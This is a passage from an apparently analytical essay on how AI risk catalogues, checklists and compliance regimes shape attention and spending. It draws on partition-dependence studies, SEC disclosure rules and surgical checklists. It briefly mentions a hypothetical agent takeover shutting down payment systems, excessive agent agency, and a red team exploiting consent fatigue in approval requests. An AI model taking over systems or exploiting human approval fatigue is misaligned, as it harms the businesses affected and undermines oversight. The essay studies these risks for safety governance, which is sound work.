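Votes alone would not be a better guide. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners are worried about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. People may worry about a risk because it is serious, or because colleagues discuss it and vendors sell products against it. Incident data can correct for the influence of colleagues and vendors. Wilson said that the risks were purely theoretical when the project made its first list, and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to affect the decision. In OWASP's September 2026 announcement, he described the new method as testing the community's expertise against real incidents.

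Misinformation shows the benefit of counting incidents. If practitioners still thought of it as a chatbot giving a wrong answer, they could easily have overlooked how often other software now acts on such answers. The quarter weight for incidents raised the entry by two places. With votes alone, some companies would have paid less attention to a failure that was already happening to others. Excessive agency climbed from sixth to third with support from both the vote and the incidents, and that agreement makes it harder to dismiss as a fashionable concern.

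OWASP's method also lets practitioners vote for a risk because of the harm it might do, even if it has never occurred and so adds nothing to an incident count. Giving votes three-quarters of the weight therefore partly protects against neglecting catastrophes, but only if voters think about rare, severe outcomes, which security practitioners may have little experience of judging.

### Pricing hypothetical disasters

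Insurers face the same lack of records when they cover terrorism, because major attacks are too rare for past claims to be much guide. For years the US government has required them to estimate what hypothetical attacks would cost, as part of the data it collects under the Treasury's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes using this data collection as a model for the most severe AI risks.

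For the takeover, such an exercise might assume that an agent shuts down the payment systems of 500 firms for a week. Each insurer would check which of those firms it covers and estimate the claims, and the government would add up the results. The total would replace a label like "severe" with an amount of money before any such event happened.

An insurer's estimate of the damage would show how likely the event has to be before it matters more than routine failures, though not how likely it is. If the event would cost $100 billion and runaway computing bills cost all companies together $500 million a year, the event would have the larger expected loss if its yearly chance were above 1 in 200. Experts could then debate whether the chance is above that figure, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

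The exercise would depend heavily on which scenarios the government chose, since nobody would price a disaster it hadn't described. Insurers would also know most about losses their policies cover. A pandemic started with an AI system's help would cause deaths and disruption far beyond what any insurance contract covers, so the total could be much too low for the gravest risks.

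## Does a flat list change how people divide attention and money?

A catalogue with no scores or incident counts could still affect a company's priorities, because people tend to spread both money and probability across whatever categories they see. Splitting a category into several usually raises its total share even though the risk hasn't changed, an effect psychologists call partition dependence.

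Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed event the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know about the events. According to *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, a preference for equal shares makes judgements depend on how items are grouped only when people also pay too little attention to the size of each group. A manager who fully accounted for how much each entry covers would spend the same on wasted computing whether it took up one line or four.

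### How splitting an entry raises its share

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent has $1 million to spend on ten risks, four of which could lead to a catastrophe. If the manager divides the money evenly, each risk gets $100,000. An engineer then replaces the entry for the looping query with four entries: repeated price queries, repeated messages to suppliers, needlessly long answers and duplicated reports. An even split over the 13 entries gives each one about $77,000, so the same computing waste now gets about $308,000.

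Merging the four gravest entries into one called "catastrophic risk" would do them more harm than splitting the looping query.

| Version of the list | Share for the looping query | Share for the four gravest risks together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten entries | 10% | 40% |
| Looping query split into four | 31% | 31% |
| Four gravest risks merged into one | 14% | 14% |

NIST's list of twelve generative AI risks combines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a single entry, which would get 8% of an evenly divided budget. If each kind of weapon had its own entry, the four together would get 27%.

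Few managers would divide a budget so mechanically. Suppose the manager thinks the looping query deserves 1% of the money and the precursor purchase 30%, but settles halfway between these shares and an even split. With ten entries, the looping query gets $55,000 and the precursor purchase gets $200,000. After the engineer splits the looping query, it gets $159,000 and the precursor purchase gets $188,000. Spending on the nuisance nearly triples, and nobody may notice the cuts that fund it because they are spread over the other nine risks.

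### Missing branches

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment on this subject that they published in 1978. College students looked at a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, and estimated what percentage of a car's failures to start each branch caused. The full tree had six branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing, so they should have added the share of those branches to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

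| Group | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | What "other" should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first student group gave most of the missing share to the branches still on the page. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

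Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (2012 reprint) also reports that people who saw one branch as two separate pieces gave it more importance, as the manager did with the looping query.

The missing branches are a reason to list nuisances and catastrophes together. Engineers who use a list of only operational failures would probably underestimate everything under "other", including the takeover. Leaving catastrophes off the list could take far more attention away from them than splitting nuisances into many entries might.

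### Probabilities and the wording of a question

The wording of a question can suggest a grouping even without a list. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" and "Will the hottest day of next week be Sunday?" have the same answer. Someone who hears the first may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from a probability of one half. The second suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of one seventh.

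Ding and Feldman's *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025) repeated four 2003 experiments on this effect by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, using 603 American participants. In one of the originals, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged how likely a job candidate was to succeed. The median answer was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the wording that brought all the candidates to mind. In the repeat, the effect appeared again in most of the estimation tasks, but it was weaker. There was no consistent support for it in the one experiment where people chose between gambles, so a distorted estimate may not always lead to a distorted decision.

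Partition dependence might also help explain the high estimates in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study of AI risks. Experts rated each of the 24 risks separately, so the number of risks shouldn't have diluted their answers. But for each risk they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, and an even split would put 20 on "catastrophic". An expert who believed the chance of catastrophe was 1%, but started at 20% and adjusted only four-fifths of the way, would answer 4.8%. That is close to the lowest average in the study. Researchers could check by giving some experts a scale with three mild levels merged into one. If those experts put more points on catastrophe, the scale has been raising the estimates.

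### Dividing money among categories

In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) tested how grouping affects the way people divide money. Graduate students advised a university on how to divide financial aid among six ranges of family income. One group saw five ranges up to $75,000 and one above it, while the other saw one range up to $75,000 and five above it. The students knew that the ranges were arbitrary.

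Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, report that one group of students gave 95.9% of the money to families with incomes up to $75,000, while a second group, whose form was laid out differently, gave them 47.7%. An even split across the categories on each form would have given those families 83% and 17% respectively. Both groups therefore favoured poorer families, but the layout of the form still shifted about half of the budget.

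Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with 121 people at Wesleyan University, where students had recently been arguing about financial aid, and got 94.7% and 49.4%. They then showed another 98 people both sets of ranges side by side, assigned each person one set by the last digit of their student number, and got 93.0% and 51.7%. People may treat the categories as a hint about what matters, but that can't fully explain partition dependence, because this second group could see that the ranges carried no such hint. It would be fairly sensible to read a catalogue from NIST or IBM that way, since their staff presumably had reasons for choosing the entries.

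Another experiment by Fox, Ratner and Lieb more closely resembles the choice between a flat taxonomy and a hierarchy. People divided a hypothetical donation among one international charity and four local ones. The international charity got an average of 21% of the money when all five were in a flat list, and 55% when the four local charities were grouped under a single "local" heading. If people treated risks the same way, grouping four kinds of computing waste under one heading would leave more money for a catastrophic risk listed beside that heading, without removing any entry.

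The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler studied the same habit in retirement savings plans in 2001. A saver who divides contributions evenly among the funds on offer puts 80% into shares if the plan has four share funds and one bond fund, but 20% if it has one share fund and four bond funds. The employer therefore largely determines how much risk such a saver takes by choosing which funds to offer.

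Later replications suggest that the effect is real but that the early studies exaggerated its size. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, recruited 607 Americans online and repeated three of the experiments by Fox and his co-authors. The grouping mattered in all three, but the difference between groups shrank from 3.5 standard deviations to 2.1 in the financial aid task and from 1.3 to 0.4 in a second task. Other researchers tried three times to reproduce a study in which people took sweets from bowls, and the arrangement of the bowls made no reliable difference. The effect therefore seems stronger when people fill in a table of percentages, which is much more like a budget spreadsheet, than when they pick things they like.

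### Does expertise help?

Experts seem to be less affected than students, but it is hard to say by how much. The mechanics should have raised their estimate for "other" by 38 percentage points. They raised it by 15.5, or 41% of the needed adjustment, even though they worked on the subject every day. Students with the same branches missing made 16% of the needed adjustment. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little too strong given these numbers, but 16 mechanics are too few to settle it.

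Fox and his co-authors found a weaker effect among people with more relevant experience and among people with stronger preferences about the options. Li tested experience again and found no sign that it weakened the effect. In Xing's experiments, students who received financial aid had an obvious stake in the question, but the form's layout influenced them as much as it did everyone else.

Professionals make similar errors in decisions closer to their work. Xing and colleagues describe a study in which primary care providers choosing treatments for imaginary patients were less likely to pick the more aggressive treatments when the form grouped them than when it listed each separately. Ding and Feldman cite research in which experienced human resources staff picked applicants who varied more on whichever characteristic the researchers had used to group them.

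None of these people were AI risk managers, and a list might influence managers either less or more than it influenced them. A manager who has seen years of computing bills probably has a firm idea of how much to spend guarding against the looping query. Nobody has that kind of experience with a catastrophe caused by an AI agent, so the manager's view of how much to spend guarding against the precursor purchase is likely to be less firm, and the list may influence it more.

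### Vivid risks and tiresome alarms

A severe risk may attract attention even in a list full of nuisances. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They overestimated rare, dramatic causes and underestimated common, undramatic ones. On average, they estimated 564 deaths from tornadoes, when the true figure was about 100, and about 1,500 from diabetes, when it was nearly 39,000. Slovic and colleagues attribute these errors to availability: people judge an event as more likely if they can easily imagine or remember an example. They warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. A page about AI-designed viruses might therefore hold a reader's attention better than twenty pages about computing costs.

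But availability can also make people underestimate catastrophes. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. A company that has only seen inflated bills from its agents might likewise assume that they can do nothing worse. Even specialists' worries can differ from their severity ratings, as the Delphi study's vote on overreliance showed.

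A second worry about long lists is alarm fatigue. Hospital monitors often sound because a sensor has slipped or a patient has moved, and staff who hear hundreds of these alarms may start to respond slowly or not at all. This response is partly reasonable. If 995 of 1,000 alarms need no action, a nurse who ignores the next one will usually be right, but the five that matter sound much like the rest. Microsoft's red team exploited the same problem with approval requests, where it is called consent fatigue.

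A static catalogue is only slightly like a stream of alarms. Alarms arrive one at a time and interrupt other work, while a reader can see a whole catalogue at once, compare its entries and reread them. Most importantly, people who get false alarms learn to expect more of them. The entry on the looping query describes a real problem, so reading it gives nobody a reason to disbelieve the entry on the takeover. Readers may still get bored and skim a long catalogue, but not because they have learned to distrust it.

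Routine checks of every entry in a flat list can make people less attentive to the serious risks. If the owners of 40 entries must confirm every month that nothing has changed, the company collects 480 confirmations a year, nearly all of them uneventful. By the third year, the person who confirms that no customer is misusing precursor chemicals may be doing so without checking. The company could reduce this danger by checking nuisances once a year, or by replacing the monthly check with an automatic spending limit.

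### Do stories of catastrophe distract people from other harms?

Some critics of AI companies make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

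Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

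Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. The only hint that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop was just short of significance after the same correction, and it didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

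In these results, worry about existential risk rose, while worry about immediate harm stayed level or rose slightly. This counts against a simple model of attention in which concern is a fixed quantity and more worry about one risk must mean less about another. By analogy, adding a catastrophic risk to a list needn't make readers care less about the other entries.

Ratings don't show how people would divide a fixed budget, because a participant can give two risks ten out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi did collect some rankings, which force a choice between risks, but they based their conclusion on ratings. They also tested whether catastrophes crowd out immediate harms that were themselves serious, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The worry about flat lists is that nuisances crowd out catastrophes. Their participants were members of the public who read five headlines, so the results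 can't show whether this happens to an engineer who has 40 entries to get through before a deadline.

### What companies and governments pay attention to

Companies' public documents give some direct evidence about attention to AI risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied 200 of the world's thousand largest listed companies. They collected 539 annual reports and other documents, and recorded which of the MIT repository's 24 risks each company acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none.

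Five risks accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. An even spread across the 24 risks would have given any five of them 21%. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics or the centralisation of power, which the Delphi experts rated among the most severe risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged that AI might pursue goals its makers didn't intend.

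The companies had no common list of risks to report on, so a flat list did not cause this pattern. They chose what to write about, and the researchers sorted their statements afterwards. A flat list would probably have helped the neglected risks by giving each one a line that a company had to fill in or leave visibly blank. Saeri and colleagues recommend something similar, a standard set of risks for every company, plus others that depend on its sector and its role in AI.

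Public statements are an imperfect measure of what companies do, because a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is also a broad category, so its place in the top five may reflect worries about hacking more than about mass death.

Governments' documents emphasise different risks. For *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a language model sorted more than 950 laws, policies and similar documents by the same 24 risks. The most covered were governance failure, security weaknesses in AI systems, and lack of transparency. The devaluation of human effort was among the least covered, although it was in the companies' top five. These differences probably reflect what each group is responsible for, and attention was uneven long before anyone arranged the risks in a table.

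The distribution of proposed remedies is harder to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* is a database that labels 2,206 measures from 47 published frameworks by the risk each measure addresses. Users can count the measures for any risk, but the count would be a poor guide to how much effort the risk receives. One framework might list "test the model" as a single measure while another splits it into six, which is another form of partition dependence. A limit on retries and an international inspection regime would each count as one measure. The initiative also excluded documents about a single risk, so even a detailed plan for preventing AI-assisted biological attacks wouldn't add to the total.

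The initiative states that the database shows what people propose, not what organisations use or what works. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier version, with 831 measures from 13 frameworks, in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) made a related criticism of that version and extended it with measures that organisations took after real incidents. These additions bring the database closer to practice, but like any record of incidents, they leave out catastrophes that haven't happened.

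### An experiment that would test it

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the layout of an AI risk catalogue changes how people spend money. One could be fairly simple. Researchers would recruit people who manage AI risks at work, describe the purchasing agent to them, and ask each to divide $1 million among the same set of risks. Chance would decide which version of the list each person saw:

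- ten risks in a flat list
- the same list with the looping query split into four entries
- the split list with the four entries under one heading
- the split list with a severity grade beside each entry.

A fifth group would get the description of the agent and no list. All the groups would read the same facts about each risk, so that a longer list wouldn't also give its readers more information.

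The main result would be the share of money that each group gave to the takeover and the precursor purchase. If that share fell when the looping query was split into several entries, and recovered with the heading or the grades, the layout would be causing the problem and changing it could fix it. If the fifth group, working without a list, gave these grave risks the smallest share, even a badly arranged list would be better than none. A week later, the researchers could ask everyone to name the risks they remembered, which would test attention separately from money.

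The answers in one of Xing's groups had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 250 people in each group, or 1,250 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift between two groups. That many risk managers would be hard to find, so the researchers might have to compare only the first two versions or settle for detecting larger shifts.

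Experiments with hypothetical money also leave out the influence of bosses, colleagues and last year's budget. Researchers could track real spending before and after companies adopted a new catalogue, but they would have to separate the effect of the catalogue from that of the people who enforce it. An auditor who expects a control for every entry could lead a company to spread its money evenly even if its managers had no tendency to do so.

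## What do catalogues reward when they become compliance checklists?

An auditor can expect a control for every entry only once a voluntary catalogue has become a requirement, which usually happens gradually. A compliance team copies the entries into a questionnaire that engineers must complete before launch. A large customer sends the same questionnaire to its suppliers, and those that leave it blank lose the contract. Auditors check the answers, and a legislature may eventually protect companies that followed the catalogue. The entries can stay the same, but readers are now trying to produce acceptable answers as well as find dangers.

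### From catalogue to questionnaire to law

IBM's researchers designed Risk Atlas Nexus partly to help companies with compliance questionnaires. According to the *AI Risk Atlas* paper, companies usually require one before they put a model into production, and business owners, compliance officers and ethics officers may all have to approve it. The tool helps a company build the questionnaire around a chosen taxonomy, and a language model can help draft the answers. The researchers expect this to save work and reduce errors. They would involve people in some of these steps "only when necessary", though they also consider human oversight and manual checks essential for compliance and audits.

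How well this works depends on which answers a person checks. The same form may have one line for whether the purchasing agent has a limit on retries and another for whether somebody screens orders for precursor chemicals. If the language model wrongly enters "yes" for the retry limit, the company wastes a few hundred dollars on a looping query, whereas a wrong "yes" for the screening could contribute to mass death.

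A company can also record that a risk in the Atlas doesn't apply to its system, which helps it demonstrate how it governs risk. The record is useful because a later reader can challenge the company's reason. "The agent buys only office supplies" is a good reason to skip the precursor purchase until the agent starts ordering for a laboratory. But marking a risk "not applicable" also takes less work than any other answer on the form.

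Companies seeking certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, must list the controls they have chosen and justify those they left out, and outside auditors check their management system. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a process for handling risks, not that a particular agent is safe.

NIST states that the actions in its voluntary AI framework are not a checklist, but state legislators have given the framework legal weight. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can have a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The profile suggests just over 200 actions for its twelve risks, and the word "substantially" leaves open how many and which of them a company must take. Colorado's legislature included a related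 defence in its 2024 AI law, naming both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but later postponed the law.

### Rewarding what appears on the bill

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who has several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. Because time spent on one task leaves less for the rest, rewarding the tasks that are easier to measure draws effort away from the others, even if the employee works just as hard as before.

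Suppose an engineer at the purchasing company has 25 days in a quarter for risk work. Spending *t* days on cost control saves $30,000 × √*t* in wasted computing, and spending *t* days on screening orders reduces the expected loss from misuse by $40,000 × √*t*. Each additional day on either job therefore adds less benefit than the day before. The total benefit is largest with 9 days of cost control and 16 of screening, because at that point one more day would add the same benefit to either job.

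| Plan | Days on cost control | Days on screening | Saved on the bill | Expected loss prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 9 | 16 | $90,000 | $160,000 | $250,000 |
| Even split | 12.5 | 12.5 | $106,000 | $141,000 | $247,000 |
| Cost control only | 25 | 0 | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

Now the company offers the engineer a bonus of a tenth of any reduction in the bill. The engineer would earn $9,000 under the plan with the largest total benefit and $15,000 by dropping the screening, so an engineer who cared only about the bonus would drop it. Savings on the bill would rise by two-thirds, but the total benefit would fall by 40%.

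The company can't easily fix this with a second bonus for screening, because nobody can observe a drop in expected loss. If the chance of misuse is 1 in 1,000 a year, the quarter will almost certainly pass without misuse whether the engineer screened orders for 16 days or none, so a bonus for quarters without misuse would reward luck. The company could count screened orders instead, but that would reward the engineer for approving them quickly.

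Holmström and Milgrom showed that weakening the reward for the measured task, or paying a fixed salary, can be better. In this example, a salaried engineer who splits their time evenly does about $97,000 more good than one chasing the bonus. They also considered dividing the tasks. One employee could earn a bonus for cutting the computing bill while another screened orders on a salary.

The example assumes that the tasks compete for time and that the engineer cares only about the reward. In practice, an engineer who checks the logs for a looping query might also notice a strange order, so a reward for cost control could improve both tasks. Many engineers would also refuse to abandon a safety check for an extra $6,000. A measured reward could move effort towards nuisances in the way the model describes, but no published study appears to have measured whether this happens in teams that manage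 AI risks.

### Counting covered entries

A checklist can have the same effect without a bonus if the company's score is the number of entries with a control. Suppose a questionnaire lists six operational nuisances and four grave hazards. A control takes two days to build for a nuisance and ten for a grave hazard, and the team has 22 days. It could build controls for all six nuisances and one grave hazard, for a score of seven, or for one nuisance and two grave hazards, for a score of three.

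| Controls built in 22 days | One point each | Grave hazards worth 3 | Grave hazards worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six nuisances, one grave hazard | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| One nuisance, two grave hazards | 3 | 7 | 13 |

If each entry is worth one point, the team scores more than twice as much by concentrating on nuisances. Making a grave hazard worth three points doesn't change that choice. The weight has to exceed five before grave hazards become the better choice, because a control for one takes five times as long to build as a control for a nuisance. Someone who set the weights by severity alone, without considering build time, could easily set them too low.

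The company could instead make some items mandatory. If a control for the precursor purchase is mandatory, the team will build it and spend its other 12 days on the nuisances. If controls for all four grave hazards are mandatory, the team needs 40 days and has 22. It can ask for more time, delay the launch, or find a quicker way to satisfy the auditor.

A team can satisfy a checklist item with less work by writing a policy instead of building a control. If the auditor accepts a half-day document stating that staff "monitor customer orders for misuse" as readily as a working control, the team can write four such documents, build all six nuisance controls, and score ten out of ten in 14 days with nothing in place against a catastrophe. It could also mark three grave hazards as not applicable and report full coverage of the remaining seven. Weights and mandatory items therefore help only to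 the extent that someone can tell a working control from a description of one.

### Compliance on paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this problem in employment law. American civil rights laws banned discrimination but left employers unsure how to comply. In 1992 Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how they responded by setting up equal opportunity offices and written rules. She called these "symbolic structures" because they showed regulators and courts that an employer was making an effort, while leaving managers much of their freedom to carry on as before. In later work, she and her colleagues found that federal judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

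Symbolic structures can still have real effects. In 2006 the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared 708 private employers over three decades. Making a particular person or committee responsible for progress did the most to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while diversity training did little. In a questionnaire about AI risks, a question about who can stop a dangerous order might likewise achieve more than one about whether staff have completed a course, but that is an analogy from a different field.

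New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, in which an auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it, a situation they called "null compliance". A company that answers "not applicable" on an AI risk questionnaire creates the same difficulty, unless it has to give a reason that an outsider can check.

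### What happened to compulsory lists of risks

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long required public companies to describe in an annual report, the 10-K, what makes their shares a risky investment. By 2020 it considered these lists of risks too long and too generic. Its new rule, published in the Federal Register (2020), cites research finding that risk sections grew by more than 50% in word count between 2006 and 2014, while other sections grew by about 10%.

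Commenters blamed the fear of lawsuits. An extra paragraph costs a company almost nothing, while a missing one could help shareholders sue if things go wrong. Unlike the engineer's bonus, this incentive rewards covering everything, but the reader still ends up with trivial and grave risks side by side. The SEC quoted a Supreme Court warning about burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

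The SEC's rule required companies to group their risks under headings to help readers navigate. Risks that could apply to any company had to go at the end, under "General Risk Factors", though the SEC preferred that companies avoid this heading by explaining how each risk affected them specifically. A section longer than 15 pages needed a summary of no more than two pages. The rule also changed what companies had to disclose from the "most significant" risks to "material" ones, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important.

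The SEC asked whether companies should have to list their most significant risks first. Several commenters were in favour. One opponent said that many risks are too uncertain to rank, and that the order could create liability. General Motors pointed out that many companies already listed all their risks in order of importance, and that compulsory headings would prevent this. The SEC let each company choose the order. It also adopted a heading for general risks, despite a warning that investors would treat the risks under it as a "second-class tier".

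That heading sorts risks by how specific they are to a company, which has little to do with severity. A war or a pandemic threatens almost every company, so it counts as general and goes at the back. This order is reasonable for an investor choosing between two companies, since a danger they share gives no reason to prefer either, but it misleads anyone who reads the list to find the worst things that could happen.

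Kingsley and Jaconi (2026), in *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility*, followed 427 of the largest listed American companies through five years under the rule. Nearly a third used the general heading every year. The risks they most often put there included natural and man-made catastrophes, tax changes, dividends and share buybacks. The other headings were often vague too, and 75 companies listed 20 or more risks under one of them.

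The lists also kept growing. According to Deloitte and the USC Marshall Arkley Institute (2023), the average risk section was about 12 pages long before the rule and 13 a year later. Kingsley and Jaconi put it at 14.3 pages, with 32 risks, by the fifth year. The new summaries explain only part of the first year's growth. Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi (2021), in *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules*, found that sections grew to more than 12.5 pages even without them, and that 64% of companies added risks. The rule therefore didn't shorten large companies' lists, but we can't tell from these figures whether it lengthened them, because there was no comparison group and companies also had a pandemic and trade disputes to write about.

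In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, a speech from February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins recalled that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on what kept managers awake at night. He suggested publishing a common list of risks that affect most companies, such as natural disasters, for each company to refer to, and protecting companies from some lawsuits if they leave out the effects of well-publicised events that are likely to affect most firms. The protection from lawsuits would address the incentive behind the long lists more directly. A common list would make room for risks specific to each company, but it would also remove many catastrophes from the annual report.

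### What companies disclose about AI

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual filings for mentions of AI. The share of companies that mentioned it in their risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. For 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Some of these companies may have little to do with AI but fear competitors that use it, and others may have copied a paragraph that other companies were adding.

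The researchers then read the AI risk statements of 50 companies: the ten largest listed American technology firms, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk. The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks from AI, 8 on competition, 5 on harms to society and 2 on reputation. No filing mentioned dangerous capabilities, lost jobs, environmental harm or risks from several AI systems interacting. Much of the language was boilerplate, and the large technology firms tended to attribute harms to other people's misuse of AI.

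This resembles the gap that Saeri and colleagues found in companies' wider public documents, but is weak evidence of neglect, because the SEC asks only about risks to the company and its investors, and fifty companies are a small sample. The study does show what companies disclose on a form about investors' losses. A company can complete the form properly by describing a fine under the EU's AI Act without mentioning the people the law is meant to protect.

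In 2026, JPMorgan Chase listed AI as a standalone risk factor in a 10-K for the first time, according to *AI won't stay in its risk category* (Jones, 2026), which treats the change as a sign that banks are rethinking their categories. A separate entry makes AI easier to find and gives directors something specific to ask about, but it doesn't show how serious the bank considers the risk. The filing's summary of principal risks has 12 headings, from legal to people risks, and doesn't mention AI by name.

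The bank's operational heading is as mixed as any AI catalogue. It covers wrongly executed transfers and poor data management as well as health emergencies and terrorist attacks. The bank says any of its risk factors could materially harm it, which may well be true, but it gives readers no way to rank them.

### The case for checklists

The main argument for checklists is that they prevent omissions, like the missing branches that the mechanics largely overlooked in the fault-tree study. A compulsory question about the precursor purchase would at least make an engineer consider it.

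Checklists have saved lives in some settings. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals around the world that introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, though the study compared the same hospitals before and after, so other improvements may have contributed. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had required public reporting on the use of such a checklist. The hospitals reported using it for nearly every operation, but deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. One possible explanation is that some staff were ticking the boxes without making the checks. Surgeons can at least count deaths to see whether a checklist is working, but a company can't do the same when its checklist guards against a catastrophe that has never happened.

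Small firms have the most to gain from checklists. A firm with 12 employees and no risk department will probably use a checklist or do nothing, rather than carefully assess its own risks. IBM's researchers make this case, arguing that their tools raise awareness and make it easier to manage AI responsibly. They don't measure either benefit, and the benefit could shrink if a language model fills in the form, because the firm's staff might then never think about the questions.

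A compulsory item can also bring a neglected hazard to the board's attention. Atkins complains that "comply or explain" rules, which let a company skip a practice if it publishes its reasons, are mandates in effect. Companies set up a committee they may not need because they would be embarrassed to explain not having one. He considers this an abuse of disclosure rules. But that reluctance to explain would be useful if the item were a control on precursor chemicals, since directors would have to approve either the control or a published reason for doing without it. They could still approve a control that exists only on paper, so the form should also require companies to report when someone last tested it with a suspicious order and whether the agent stopped the order.

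## Are small failures early warnings of large ones?

The best argument for listing nuisances and catastrophes together is that they may be connected, because a small failure can come before a large one. A checklist treats each entry as a separate problem with its own control, so an engineer who files the looping query under computing costs and the takeover under security could miss a connection between them.

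A small failure could be connected to a large one in three ways. It may reveal a dangerous cause, as when the purchasing agent's bill rises because an intruder is using the agent. It may help trigger a disaster, as when the looping query overloads a database just as a hospital needs it. Or many small failures may add up to a large harm, though none would matter alone. Each needs a different response. For example, a limit on retries would prevent the overload but would not remove the intruder.

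### When small errors coincide

Some nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres do dangerous work with unusually few serious accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations. According to *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007), they share five habits: they track small failures, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from setbacks, and leave decisions to whoever knows most about the problem.

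These organisations treat any lapse as a possible symptom of a wider fault, partly because errors that are harmless separately may cause harm when they coincide. Weick and Sutcliffe's example is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed about 3,000 people initially. Workers had failed to refit a plate that kept water out, and storage tanks and alarms didn't work properly. The manuals were in English, which staff couldn't read, and experienced people had left.

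Some simple arithmetic shows why a harmless error can matter. Suppose an accident happens only if four safeguards fail in the same month, and each has an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing. The chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 a month. If one safeguard is already broken, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, even though the fault has hurt nobody and may cost little to repair. A broken coffee machine leaves the chance at 1 in 10,000, because it isn't one of the safeguards. (It could still be a sign of poor maintenance, which would make the other failures more likely.)

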